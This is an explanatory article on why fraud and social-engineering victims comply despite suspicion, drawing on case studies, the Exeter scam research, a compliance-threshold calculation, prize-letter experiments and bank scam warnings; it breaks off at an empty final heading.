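# Why people comply with fraud and social engineering despite suspecting it

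## What it means to suspect a request and still comply

Fraud works only if its target does something, such as sending money or reading out a password. Some targets comply because they believe the request, but others comply despite suspecting it is false. Researchers in psychology, criminology and computer security have tried to find out why the suspicion does not stop them.

On 31 October 2023, Charlotte Cowles, a financial columnist in New York, took a phone call from someone who claimed to work for Amazon. The caller told her she was a victim of identity theft and passed her to a man posing as an investigator at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. A supposed CIA agent then took over. The men said that there were warrants out for her arrest and that she should withdraw cash and give it to an undercover colleague. That evening she taped $50,000 into a shoe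 box and carried it out to a car, she recounted in *The Day I Put $50000 in a Shoe Box* (2024). More than three months later, in an interview reported by Fox News, CNN asked her whether she had ever been suspicious. "Oh, absolutely," she replied. "None of it felt right," but the "tiny chance" that the callers were telling the truth frightened her enough to cooperate.

### Doing what someone asks and believing the reasons

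Fraud is deliberate deception that promises goods, services or money that do not exist or that the deceiver never meant to provide. This is roughly the definition in *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* (Hanoch, Wood, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026), a review of fraud research in *Psychological Science in the Public Interest*. Social engineering is a wider term for manipulating people, rather than breaking technology, to get access, money or information.

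The reviewers split the fraudster's job into getting the target to accept a story and getting the target to act on it. Psychologists know much more about the first task. In a typical deception experiment, participants sort true statements from false ones, and their answers have no consequences. A person on the phone with a fraudster must also decide whether to do what the caller asks.

Suspicion is the belief, at the time of a request, that it may be deceptive or improper, without being certain. Compliance is doing what someone asks, whether or not one believes the reasons given. Private acceptance is believing those reasons. Cowles certainly complied, but it is much harder to say how far she privately accepted the story.

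The social psychologist Herbert Kelman showed in the 1950s that people can comply without changing their beliefs to match. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, described an early study in which seventh-grade pupils heard a talk about comic books that contradicted their opinions and then wrote essays giving their views. One group got strong encouragement, and the promise of an attractive reward, for siding with the speaker, while another had much more freedom. The pressured pupils conformed more in their essays, but a separate questionnaire showed that the freer pupils had changed their opinions more.

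Kelman went on to distinguish three kinds of influence in *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958). People may accept influence to win a reward or approval from someone (compliance), to keep up a relationship that matters to their sense of who they are (identification), or because what they hear fits their values (internalization). Kelman's "compliance" is therefore narrower than the everyday sense of doing what one is asked, for whatever reason. Someone who sends money to a fake disaster charity out of pity complies in the everyday sense but probably not in Kelman's.

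To test the scheme, he played Black college freshmen one of four taped interviews about the US Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker appeared to have power over things the students wanted, another was attractive to them, another was credible, and a control speaker had none of these advantages. The students then filled in one questionnaire under the speaker's surveillance, one after only being reminded of the speaker, and one with neither surveillance nor a reminder. Students who had heard the speaker with power over rewards showed a change of opinion only under surveillance, while those who had heard the credible speaker showed it on all three questionnaires.

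The experiment involved opinions rather than payments, so it cannot show how often fraud victims act without believing. But it suggests why a fraudster who relies on threats would want to stay in contact until the victim has handed over the money. Cowles's callers kept her on the phone for about five hours and told her she was under surveillance.

### From an odd cue to certainty

"I knew something was wrong" can describe at least four states of mind: noticing an odd cue, consciously doubting, believing fraud is likely, and being sure of it.

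Troy Hunt, who runs the data-breach notification service Have I Been Pwned, noticed something odd during a phishing attack but did not come to doubt the email, because the oddity had an innocent explanation. In March 2025 he received a phishing email, a deceptive message that seeks a click, a password or data, which appeared to come from Mailchimp, the company that handled his mailing list. He followed the link, and his password manager did not fill in his password as it normally would on the right site. He typed it in himself, and the attackers exported about 16,000 records. In *A Sneaky Phish Just Grabbed my Mailchimp Mailing List*, Hunt asks why the missing password didn't stop him. He answers that this failure is not unusual, since many legitimate services register a customer on one web domain and take logins on another. He was also jet-lagged.

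Cowles went further, because she consciously doubted the story ("None of it felt right") and gave it only a "tiny chance" of being true, which means she thought fraud much more likely. She became certain only after the car had gone, when she could not reach the supposed agent. Clark (2024), in *Finance columnist goes viral after admitting to being scammed out of $50,000*, reports that she then told the woman on the line, "You are lying to me."

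Suspicion covers conscious doubt and the belief that fraud is likely. It does not include noticing a cue but explaining it away, or being certain of fraud. The distinction matters in practice because a more obvious cue might have saved Hunt, but it is much less clear what another cue would have done for Cowles, who by her own account already thought the story was probably false.

Many people never notice anything odd about a request. According to *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (Levine, 2014), people tend to believe what others tell them, and this tendency serves them well. Timothy Levine, the communication researcher who devised the theory, explains why in *When to believe lies*. Most people are honest unless they have a reason not to be, and checking every statement would make communication unworkable. People therefore don't consider that someone may be lying until something prompts them to.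 Levine draws on hundreds of experiments in which participants tried to tell truths from lies. They were right 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%, and they leaned towards belief even when the researchers had warned them to expect lies.

Truth-default theory explains well why some victims never suspect anything. It can also explain Hunt's case, where the cue was too ordinary to trigger suspicion. It explains less about Cowles, because she was already suspicious. But the 54% figure is relevant to her case. If people are this bad at judging honesty from what someone tells them, a feeling that a caller is lying (or isn't) is weak evidence, and a person may have good reason not to act on it alone.

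### How anyone knows what a person suspected

Researchers can measure suspicion by asking people at the time, asking them later, or inferring it from what they did, but all three methods have problems.

Asking people whether they suspect a request while they are dealing with it avoids faulty memory. But if people do not think about honesty until something prompts them, the question "do you think this is genuine?" may create the doubt that the researcher records. Researchers are also not usually present when a real fraudster calls, and they cannot threaten participants with prison in a staged request. Hanoch and colleagues report that surveys rarely measure how stress or strong emotion affects susceptibility to fraud, and that only a handful of studies have manipulated emotion directly. *The Cyberpsychology of Deception*, a smaller review limited to data from actual scam victims, found only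 18 empirical studies, with widely varying methods. Commentators on the 2026 review, quoted by the Association for Psychological Science in *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms*, want researchers to study scams in real time.

Most of what we know about victims' doubts therefore comes from asking them afterwards, when they know that it was a fraud. Hindsight bias may distort their answers, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias* describes a typical memory test, in which a researcher asks how many muscles humans use for talking. A participant might guess 30. Later the researcher reveals that the answer is 72 and asks the participant to recall the original guess. People tend to remember their guesses as closer to the correct answer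 than they were, and the bias appears even when researchers ask them to ignore what they have learned.

*Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* describes three components of hindsight bias, which can occur separately: people misremember their earlier judgement, come to see the outcome as inevitable, or come to feel that they foresaw it. A fraud victim who put the chance of a scam at 20% during the call might later recall 60%. Another might remember the 20% correctly and still feel that she "knew all along". An interviewer who hears only "I had a bad feeling" cannot tell whether the victim had doubts during the call or only came to think so after learning of the fraud.

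Hindsight bias may be partly reversible. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022), each participant judged the probability of an outcome three times. Judgements were higher when participants knew the outcome, as usual, but came down again when the researchers then asked them to judge as if they didn't yet know it. So the wording of an interview question probably matters, though it still doesn't reveal what a particular victim thought at the time.

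Cowles's recollections show the difficulty. She told CNN that none of it felt right. In her essay, she also mentions a moment that made her think the callers were legitimate, probably when they read out her Social Security number. Both may be accurate, since her belief could easily have risen and fallen over five hours, but she made neither statement that day. Hunt's account is better evidence in this respect because he published the first version, which already mentioned the missing password, 34 minutes after the timestamp on the phishing email, although he knew by then how it had ended.

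Reporting is the easiest behaviour to count, but it is a poor measure of suspicion. In a US survey by Gallup (2026), 79% of scam victims said they had told at least one entity about the scam, while only 13% had reported it to the FTC or federal law enforcement. Hanoch and colleagues cite other data in which close to 90% of victims reported to no agency, banks included. The results depend heavily on whom researchers ask and what they count as a report. People also stay silent out of embarrassment or because they don't know whom to tell, and a report made after the money has gone shows only that the victim found out eventually. Actions before the payment, such as stopping to ring the bank or asking the caller for proof, are more informative because they are signs of doubt at a known time.

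### The compliance threshold

A person can really think a request is probably fraudulent and still comply without being confused or overwhelmed, because the best choice depends on what is at stake as well as how likely fraud is.

Let p be the probability that the request is genuine, G the gain from complying if it is genuine, and L the loss from complying if it is not. Let c be the loss a person expects from refusing whether or not the request is genuine, such as the unpleasantness of calling a stranger a liar. A penalty that follows only from refusing a genuine request belongs in G, because complying avoids it.

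Complying has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L. Refusing has a value of −c. Complying is therefore better when

pG − (1 − p)L > −c

Collecting the terms in p gives p(G + L) > L − c, and so

**p > (L − c) / (G + L)**

The right-hand side is the compliance threshold, the probability above which complying has a higher expected value than refusing. It need not be 50%. A large G lowers it, so paying a small fee for a huge prize can look like a reasonable gamble even at long odds. A large c also lowers it, as when turning down advice would insult the adviser. If refusing would do as much harm as the fraud, the threshold is zero, and even someone certain of the fraud does no worse by complying than by refusing.

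Suppose a letter demands £500 and threatens a £20,000 penalty for ignoring it. The recipient thinks there is a 5% chance that the demand is genuine, and refusing costs nothing in itself, so c = 0. If it is genuine, the recipient owes the £500 anyway, so the gain from paying, G, is the full £20,000 penalty avoided. (If the penalty replaced the debt, G would be £19,500 and the result would barely change.) The threshold is 500/20,500, or about 2.4%. Since 5% is above that, a person who is 95% sure that the letter is a fraud still does better, on average, to pay than to ignore it.

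Twenty such letters, one of them genuine, make this easier to see. Paying them all hands £9,500 to fraudsters. Ignoring them all costs £20,000.

Cowles had more at stake whether she complied or refused. At the same 5% chance, giving up $50,000 is better than refusing only if avoiding the harm is worth more than $950,000. Many people would value staying out of prison or keeping their family safe at more than that, and her callers had exploited both fears.

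Some evidence suggests that people respond to stakes as well as to credibility. Hanoch and colleagues describe experiments on sweepstakes and investment scams in which participants' own ratings of an offer's benefits and risks were the main predictor of whether they intended to respond. In another experiment, people more inclined to take risks were more willing to buy a fraudulent product, although they did not find the advertisements more credible. Other studies found no link between risk-taking and fraud, and most of this work measured intentions rather than money sent. Nobody has shown that victims do anything like the calculation above. The formula only describes when complying would be worthwhile given certain beliefs, and those beliefs may be poorly founded.

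G is the least reliable number in the example. The £20,000 penalty comes only from the letter, and a fraudster could threaten £200,000 just as easily. If recipients accept the threatened penalty as real and leave p unchanged, a large enough threat will always seem to justify paying. A careful recipient would lower p as the threat grows. The 5% is also questionable. The 2.4% threshold corresponds to one genuine demand for every forty false ones, and fraudsters who can send messages in bulk will easily push the proportion of genuine demands below that.

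### The value of checking

So far the recipient has had only two options. In practice there is usually a third, an independent check, which means verifying the request through a channel that the person making it does not control. Suppose that a check costs k and always gives the right answer. The recipient then pays if the demand is genuine and keeps the money if it isn't. With ignoring the letter as the zero point, the options compare as follows:

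| Option | Genuine (5%) | Fraudulent (95%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Pay | +£20,000 | −£500 | +£525 |
| Check first | +£20,000 − k | −k | +£1,000 − k |

Checking is better than paying if k is less than £475, the expected loss from a 95% chance of losing £500. It is better than ignoring the letter if k is less than £1,000. A phone call to the authority that supposedly issued the demand costs almost nothing. The person who pays at 5% therefore makes a mistake by not checking, though they may have judged the odds correctly and been right to prefer paying to ignoring the letter.

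A check is worth most to someone near the threshold, where paying and ignoring the request have about the same expected cost. In this example, its value peaks at about £488, when p is 2.4%, and falls towards zero as the recipient becomes more certain that the request is genuine or fraudulent. Someone who isn't suspicious enough to refuse can therefore still have ample reason to phone and check.

Even real checks are imperfect, and a check through the wrong channel is worthless. Military Consumer, a US government advice site, tells people worried about an Amazon purchase to log in through the website or app, not to call back the number used to call them. It recommends a free online credit report to anyone told that criminals have opened accounts in their name, and warns that no one legitimate will ask them to keep the matter secret.

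Secrecy matters because it raises k. Cowles's best friend is a lawyer, whom she could easily have called on an ordinary day. But the callers persuaded Cowles that she was being watched and that her husband might be behind the identity theft, so talking to anyone seemed dangerous. She later described the tactic as "blocking the exits". The one check she is known to have had was her Amazon account, where, according to Clark, she saw no unusual activity. By then, however, the conversation was moving on to 22 bank accounts, nine vehicles and four properties in her name, and she could not tell from her Amazon account whether those existed.

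## Mail-scam victims who sensed something was wrong and paid

Cowles paid because she was afraid of what would happen if she refused. Mail scammers more often promise something, usually a prize, and ask for a small sum to release it. In 2006 the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), then a UK consumer regulator, estimated that 3.2 million British adults a year fell for mass-marketed scams and lost a total of £3.5 billion. It asked psychologists at the University of Exeter to find out why. Their study for the OFT, *The psychology of scams* (2009), treats falling for a scam as an error of judgement and examines the errors that scammers exploit. But some of the victims they met had judged the offer fairly well and paid anyway.

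### What the victims remembered

The researchers interviewed 30 people and paid them £50 each. They recruited participants through media advertisements, complaints to the OFT and its advice line, and one of their own questionnaires. Two were relatives of victims and three had lost no money, so the analysis covers the other 25. They had lost money to scams including fake lotteries, work-from-home schemes, slimming products and racing tips. The researchers used software to count the words in the transcripts and also read them for recurring themes. The counts are little help in understanding doubt. For example, "money" came up 381 times, but that is expected in interviews about financial losses.

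Victims' accounts range from no suspicion to near certainty that the offer was false. One investor, who had worked for years in the industry the scammers described, did not recall having any doubts. Between a first and second payment, another victim "wanted it to be real" but knew "there may be something false about it". A woman who threw most scam letters away occasionally gave in to one that looked different, while telling herself she was a fool. A man sent £12 to claim a prize of about £5,800 "even though I know this is not going to happen".

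The researchers do not report how many of the 25 had doubts. The interviews show that some people remember paying despite suspicion, but not how common this is. They also don't show how often suspicion protects people, because those who distrusted the same letters and threw them away were not interviewed. Hindsight bias may have led victims to remember stronger doubts than they had at the time. Pride could have the same effect, since victims who say they never expected to win seem more like gamblers than dupes. But several interviewees called themselves foolish or greedy, which suggests that they weren't all trying to look good.

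### A £12 bet on £5,800

The man who sent £12 called it "quite a small risk" compared with the prize. The compliance threshold shows how small. If the letter is genuine, he gains £5,788 after his payment, and if it isn't, he loses £12. Assuming that refusing costs him nothing, paying is worthwhile when

p > 12 / (5,788 + 12) = 12 / 5,800 ≈ 0.2%

or about 1 in 480. On these figures he could be 99.7% sure that the letter was a fraud and still do better, on average, by paying.

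The Exeter researchers call this a long-odds gamble and compare it to playing a lottery, but unlike buying a lottery ticket, paying the £12 does not improve the victim's chance of winning. Many prize scams have no prize. In others, which the researchers call prize draw pitches, the company offers entry to a draw with a very small chance of winning, but people can enter without buying anything. The payment is therefore a bad bet however large the prize.

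He didn't know this and had to rely on his own estimate. "Probably a scam" can mean a chance of one in five that the offer is genuine, or one in five million, and it is hard to feel the difference between 1 in 480 and zero. The researchers cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people give too much weight to very unlikely outcomes. This tendency would do the most damage in a bet like this one, which breaks even at 1 in 480.

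The £12 is misleading too, because it may be only the first payment. One woman sent a supposed clairvoyant £20, was asked for £30 the next month, and then for £40. Scammers also put people who reply on "suckers lists", and earlier OFT research found that a victim had a 30% chance of falling for another scam within 12 months. Suppose that sending the £12 leads, on average, to another £500 of losses. L is then £512, and the threshold rises from 0.2% to about 8%. Someone who thinks the letter is "probably no good, but worth a punt" may well put the chance that it is genuine below that.

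Telling this man that the letter might be a scam would not have helped much, because he already thought so. The researchers suggest a publicity campaign stressing that nobody wins against a scammer, which would correct the estimate his bet depended on. They also suggest telling people that if they suspect a scam, their gut instinct is almost always right. That is good advice about unsolicited prize letters, but mainly because nearly all of them are fraudulent, including the ones people trust.

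### Money already spent and the fear of regret

The researchers also use the £12 payment as an example of the sunk cost effect, in which people let money they can't recover influence what they do next. The same man said he had already spent something on the offer and couldn't get it back, so he was going to go ahead. A gambler would have sent the £12 even if he had spent nothing before, while someone chasing a loss might not have. His interview doesn't show which he was, and he may have been both.

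A more expensive case involved a fake Spanish lottery. When asked for money, the victim objected that he understood lottery winnings weren't taxed, and a man posing as a bank manager told him that only residents of Spain were exempt. The victim sent about £780. He had doubts all along, and asked his sons, who told him at once that it was a known scam and showed him evidence. The Spanish embassy also told him it was a scam when he contacted it. He then made two more payments, and lost over £5,000 in total.

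This man carried out two independent checks, as cautious people are supposed to do, and both gave the right answer. He did not act on the results, although the calculation in the previous section assumed that people do.

The researchers suggest that he was chasing his losses. But even someone who ignored the £780 already paid might have kept paying, because each new fee was small compared with the whole prize. The mistake would then be failing to lower p after each new demand and warning. Sunk cost may also help explain that failure, since accepting that the lottery was fake meant accepting that the £780 was gone. Similarly, another victim's wife said her husband wanted to make a second payment because the scammer had built up his hopes and "he was scared of them being dashed".

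Fear of regret works differently because it can affect someone who has spent nothing. One interviewee said that if he had thrown the letter away, he would never have known whether he had lost the money. In the formula, this belongs in c, the cost of refusing, because he would go on wondering whether the letter was genuine. If he would pay £12 to avoid that, L − c and the threshold are both zero, whatever the size of the prize. Being certain that the letter was a scam would still stop him because, as the researchers point out, this kind of regret depends on believing that the good outcome could happen.

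Others seem to have responded partly to find out whether the offer was genuine. One had deleted the same email every other day before deciding to "see what it's all about". Another hesitated over a work-from-home scheme but thought that at least he would have tried it. Responding was a poor way to check because the scammer controlled the answer.

### Hiding the decision

One woman didn't tell her husband about the offer because he would probably have called her a damn fool, and she "didn't want him sticking his oar in". Such secrecy struck the researchers. To them, it was almost as if victims partly knew they were being unwise and feared that someone else would confirm it. They describe these victims as "in two minds" because they suspect a scam and so act in ways that hide the suspicion from others or from themselves.

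This draws on "multiple self" models of choice, which treat one person as several decision-makers with different aims. In the planner/doer model, which the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin published in 1981, a far-sighted planner tries to restrain a short-sighted doer, for example by locking savings away. A sceptical husband is also a restraint, and the doer avoids it by not telling him.

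The model fits the story well, but so does a simpler explanation. A woman who expects her husband to call her a fool may have no doubts about the offer herself, and hide it to avoid an argument or to surprise him with the money. Some victims may also have been following instructions, because several of the fake lottery letters warned recipients that they could lose the prize if they told friends or family. The study includes only one clear quotation about hiding the decision, and attributes the behaviour to "many" victims in one chapter and "some" in the summary.

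Whatever the motive, keeping an offer secret removes an easy independent check. In the University of Exeter's *Why people fall victim to scams*, Stephen Lea, who led the research, advised anyone worried about an offer to talk to someone else. Some fraud victims go further and mislead their bank about what a payment is for.

### The letters and the questionnaires

For their second study, the Exeter researchers analysed 583 scam communications of ten types, mostly letters. Software picked out the frequent words, and two people sorted them into categories. Words urging a small first step appeared in 98% of the documents, and words about the size of the prize, trust and scarcity in 97% each. Words connected with sunk costs appeared in 64%, and words connected with regret in 52%. These categories match the themes of the interviews, but the researchers had no legitimate mailings for comparison,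 and an honest mail-order catalogue also uses many words about ordering, value and limited offers.

Some scam mailings address the reader's suspicion directly. Racing tipsters warned against bogus tipsters. The promoter of a get-rich-quick scheme claimed to have been "very sceptical" at first and not to have believed a word of it. The scammers evidently expected readers to have doubts and thought some of them would pay anyway.

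The third study used two questionnaires to compare victims with non-victims. The first went to a panel of university volunteers and produced 103 usable replies. The second went to 1,000 households in the Somerset towns of Taunton and Yeovil and produced 116. Respondents rated statements from 0 to 10, thinking of a scam they had answered or, if they had never answered one, a scam they remembered receiving. Victims agreed more than non-victims with statements reflecting almost every kind of error.

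Victims also reported putting more mental effort into scam offers than non-victims did. This surprised the researchers, since victims might be expected to have thought too little. They suggest that the offer draws victims in, while many non-victims throw it away after a glance. If so, urging people to read scam letters more carefully could be useless or even harmful.

The evidence for this finding is weaker than the report's summary implies. Only about 11% of the first sample and 10% of the second were victims, or roughly a dozen people each time. In the first sample, people who had nearly fallen for a scam clearly reported more effort than non-victims, but the difference for actual victims narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.06). In the second, the researchers combined victims and near-victims and found a significant difference, but the four questions meant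 to measure effort had a reliability score of only 0.37, below the researchers' own minimum of 0.65. The questionnaires also asked about things like thorough reading and intellectual challenge, and a person can read a letter thoroughly without doubting it.

Victims and non-victims differed most on trust in both questionnaires. Victims were more likely to agree that they "just believed" what they were told and that there was a strong authority behind the offer. This counts against the idea that most victims see through a scam and bet on it anyway. However, victims' average agreement was modest on most scales. They may have only half believed the offer, or they may have been reluctant to admit how much they had believed it, especially in the first questionnaire, where the word "scam" was used for the offer in nearly every statement.

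### A simulated prize draw

The last Exeter study came closer to a real scam. The researchers posted 10,000 copies of a fake prize-draw letter, half to the general public and half to people who had reportedly entered postal lotteries. They varied the size of the prize, how official the letter looked, and whether it tried to excite recipients about winning. In the "cold" version, recipients first saw a letter explaining the research. In the "hot" version, they first saw the scam letter and found the explanation only if they opened it. Both versions included a questionnaire, and nobody could send money.

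The researchers received 422 usable replies to the cold version and 525 to the hot one. People who had responded to a scam before were more inclined to respond to this one, averaging about 3 on a 0 to 10 scale of intention in both versions, against roughly 1 for everyone else. A larger prize raised intentions slightly in the cold version but had no overall effect in the hot one, so people may overestimate how much the size of a prize sways them. This result fits poorly with the gambling explanation, because a bigger prize should attract more victims if they are weighing the prize against the odds.

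In an annexe, the researchers report a factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. Wanting the money and wanting to respond formed one group, while doubting the letter and finding it unreliable belonged to another. The correlation between the groups was only −0.26, so they shared about 7% of their variation. How much a person doubted the letter would therefore be a weak predictor of how much the offer attracted them.

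The split is consistent with people doubting a letter and still wanting to answer it, but it may instead reflect how the statements were worded. Every statement in the second group was negative, including ones about boredom and dislike, and questionnaire answers often cluster by whether the wording is positive or negative. Belief also mattered more than the split suggests. The statement "I believed that the letter came from an official institution" fell in the same group as wanting to respond.

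Three of the researchers, Fischer, Lea and Evans, later published a version of the work in a psychology journal as *Why do individuals respond to fraudulent scam communications and lose money?* (2013). They drew on 23 victim interviews, the questionnaires and the simulated mailing, and found that people who had complied with scams differed from others mainly in their response to very large rewards, their excitement at the thought of winning, their reliance on signs of authority, and their self-confidence. Their abstract doesn't mention indecision.

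### Later experiments with scam letters

The Exeter interviews recorded some people's doubts years after the event. Later researchers have shown people a scam letter and immediately asked about its risks. *Call to Claim your Prize* (Wood, Liu and colleagues, 2018) used a letter based on 25 real ones that US postal inspectors had collected. The letter told readers they had won and should call an "activation number". In the first experiment, 48.8% of 211 American adults recruited online said they were at least somewhat likely to call. Asked about the risks of responding, 61% wrote that it could be a scam.

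The researchers call this "somewhat of a paradox", since most people recognised a possible scam but many would consider responding. However, they do not report how many did both. If both percentages refer to the whole sample, they add up to about 110%, so the share of participants who named a scam and were also willing to ring must be between about a tenth and nearly half. In a second experiment, with 291 people, the figures were 25.7% and 58%, which total less than 100%, so the two groups need not overlap at all.

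The questions may also have produced some of the suspicion. The researchers asked about risks after people had rated their willingness, and that question may have prompted some to write "scam". When asked about the benefits, 63.5% described the offer as legitimate, so at least a quarter called it both legitimate and a possible scam. They may have been unsure, or they may simply have been answering each question as it was asked.

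The second experiment added an activation fee. The letter promised $50,000, so the break-even odds for each fee are easy to calculate.

| Fee | Average willingness to ring (1–7) | Average perceived risk (1–10) | Break-even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.19 | 5.40 | Any chance at all |
| $5 | 2.48 | 5.86 | 1 in 10,000 |
| $100 | 2.39 | 6.18 | 1 in 500 |

Raising the fee from $5 to $100 hardly changed people's willingness to ring, though it meant risking twenty times as much money. Introducing a $5 fee, which is trivial next to $50,000, had a much larger effect, probably because any fee makes the letter look more suspicious. Wood and colleagues found that the fee no longer predicted willingness once they controlled for people's ratings of risk and benefit. Willingness fell with perceived risk and rose with perceived benefit, so a large enough benefit could outweigh suspicion.

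Stacey Wood, who led the experiments, compares such scams to "unofficial lotteries" in The Conversation's *Why are there so many suckers?* and says people overestimate their ability to back out later. *Why comply?* (Wood, Hengerer and colleagues, 2023) found that people's beliefs about their ability to control what happened next predicted how risky and how beneficial a letter seemed. Someone who expects to hang up at the first sign of trouble will see little danger in calling a number, and the Spanish lottery victim also began with a phone call. In the first of the paper's two experiments, 38.4% of participants expressed some intention to make contact, according to slides by Wood (2024).

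In one experiment, whether people believed a prize letter was genuine was a fairly weak guide to what they said they would do. Nolte (2020) showed about 700 people a letter announcing a $500,000 prize. Their ratings of its benefits accounted for 55% of the variation in their responses, while whether they thought it genuine accounted for 23%. The two are hard to separate, because a prize is worth more to someone who believes in it.

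These experiments measured only intentions, and they used letters promising large prizes, on which people might gamble despite long odds. When the offers were less spectacular, suspicion and refusal mostly went together. *Susceptibility to COVID-19 Scams* (Nolte, Hanoch and colleagues, 2021) reports a June 2020 study in which 210 people rated four fraudulent messages about the pandemic, such as a text warning of exposure to the virus and an advertisement for a supposed cure-all. On scales from 1 to 7, the messages averaged 2.5 for genuineness and 1.7 for willingness to act. A real advertisement for face masks scored higher on both, at 4.2 and 2.4.

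## Bank customers who pay after being warned

People who answer scam letters usually have to suspect the fraud on their own, but a bank may warn a customer who is making a transfer, through a message on the screen or a call from its fraud team. Some customers dismiss the message, mislead the caller and pay.

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, victims make the transfer themselves because a fraudster has deceived them about who will receive the money or what it is for. Passwords and fingerprint checks don't help, because the person logged in is the account holder. UK consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), a study for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR). In Singapore, victims made the transfers themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore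 Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*.

### How the fraudster prepares the customer

Investment fraud often starts with an online advertisement or a message. The Singapore police describe victims who join a chat group where a supposed mentor gives tips and fraudsters posing as members vouch for him. The victims put money into a fake trading website that shows their balance growing. Some get a small sum back early, which makes the site look genuine.

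Banks are more likely to question a larger transfer, show a warning, or hold the money until someone has spoken to the customer. A fraudster who knows this can tell the victim which answers to give. The fraudster can also explain the warning in advance, for example by saying that banks try to put people off cryptocurrency, so that the warning seems to confirm the explanation when it appears.

Some arithmetic shows how well this could work. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 60% chance that an investment is genuine, and then sees a warning. She believes that the bank warns 90% of customers who are paying fraudsters and only 5% of those making genuine investments. The chance that hers is genuine should then fall to

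(0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.03 / 0.39 ≈ 8%

But if the fraudster has convinced her that the bank also warns 80% of genuine investors, the same calculation gives 57%. She has read the warning and reasoned correctly about it, but she used the fraudster's 80% figure.

Bank staff depend on what customers tell them, so coached answers can mislead them too. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK banks, reviewed 60 romance fraud cases at six firms, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on detecting and responding to romance fraud from PSPs* (2025). The FCA's *Banks need to help 'break the spell' of romance scams* reports that in 42% of the cases, victims did not give the true reason for a payment when the firm asked. The FCA also found that firms missed opportunities in several instances.

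*DRN 5809541* is a decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK customers and financial firms. In this case, Mr P told Santander that nobody had instructed him to send £2,000 to a cryptocurrency exchange. The bank explained that if anyone told him to hide information from it, that was a sign of a scam. The ombudsman thought Santander had acted fairly in allowing the payment.

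In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5960587*, Mr D told Santander that a family member was advising him, when his adviser was someone from a dating app. But the fraudster had coached him very little, and he also told the bank that the scheme would give him thousands of pounds' worth of cryptocurrency for free. The ombudsman thought such clear red flags should have led Santander to do more.

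Misleading the bank does not prove that either man suspected fraud. Someone who trusts an adviser and expects the bank to be obstructive has a reason to lie to it, and Mr D may have been embarrassed about the dating app. This is why Santander's advice to Mr P was sensible. He only had to ask himself whether anyone had told him what to say, and he could do that without judging the investment.

### How many customers stop

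National Australia Bank alerts customers when a payment looks out of character or raises scam concerns. Customers abandoned A$48.5 million of payments in two months after such alerts, according to Finextra's *NAB scam warnings help Australians abandon suspect payments*. A bank official quoted in BioCatch's *Scam prevention*, a blog post by a company that sells fraud-detection software, put the figure at more than A$195 million for the six months to March 2025. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how much customers sent despite an alert. Some of the abandoned payments were probably genuine, such as a payment to an honest builder that a nervous customer cancelled.

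Many people never take in the warning. In a survey of 2,000 UK adults for Tunic Pay, a payments-security company, only 33% said they read fraud warnings before paying, according to The Paypers' *Research by Tunic Pay, Opinium shows banks' scam warnings fail*. UK banks also check whether the name a customer types matches the name on the receiving account, but a Lloyds survey found that only 24% of people would recognise that a "no match" result could mean a scam, according to Finextra's *Millions of Brits risking fraud by ignoring Confirmation of Payee warnings*. Clicking past a warning without understanding it is not a case of complying despite suspicion.

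Customers have good reason to skim warnings. In the year after October 2024, fraud made up about £116 of every £1 million sent through Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant transfer system, on Frontier's figures, so a warning on every transfer would be irrelevant to almost all the money sent. Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a review for the PSR, argues that constant warnings may tire people and teach them to click through automatically. It suggests saving warnings for riskier payments. It also suggests warning people earlier, on the marketplace or messaging app where they meet the fraudster, because some are already committed by the time they reach the payment screen.

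Axiom acknowledges that researchers have done relatively little to establish whether such measures work outside experiments. Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023) tested warnings and more prominent buttons in a simulated banking app. Researchers at the Central Bank of Ireland and Trinity College Dublin registered a similar trial, *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App*, to compare general scam advice, advice about a specific scam and a visual warning. Trials like these can show which designs work on people who haven't been prepared for the warning, but they are less informative about a customer whose online partner has spent weeks preparing her for it.

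A conversation gives the bank a chance to ask follow-up questions. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5604563*, Mrs M was sending money to a man who said at various times that he had broken equipment at work, his account was blocked and his son was ill. The bank receiving most of the money alerted Santander, which called her into a branch. Police spoke to her there under the Banking Protocol, a scheme for suspected fraud, and she then understood that it was a scam.

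When a bank's phone call fails to stop a payment, it is often hard to say who is at fault. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5284873*, HSBC rang a customer, Miss W, twice. An investigator for the service thought the bank's questions were not probing enough. HSBC objected that she had deliberately misled it and would have answered other questions just as confidently.

Coaching by fraudsters seems to greatly affect whether customers heed warnings. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6020421*, the ombudsman concluded that Mr W, whom fraudsters were coaching, would probably have gone ahead despite any further warnings. Mr B, who fell for a fake job offer in the Service's *DRN 6190711*, had not been coached. A warning from Santander eventually "resonated" with him, and the investigator thought an earlier one would have exposed the scam. But these are judgements about what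 would have happened, made to settle disputes. Published cases also overrepresent failures, because a customer whose bank talks her out of a first payment has no reason to complain.

UK banks can also hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours. In the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), 83% of UK adults said they would accept slight delays in exchange for protection from fraud. The survey for Tunic Pay found that 75% thought delays of up to 72 hours were ineffective. People can hold both views without contradiction. A delay helps if the customer spends it talking to someone other than the fraudster.

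### Asking the wrong person

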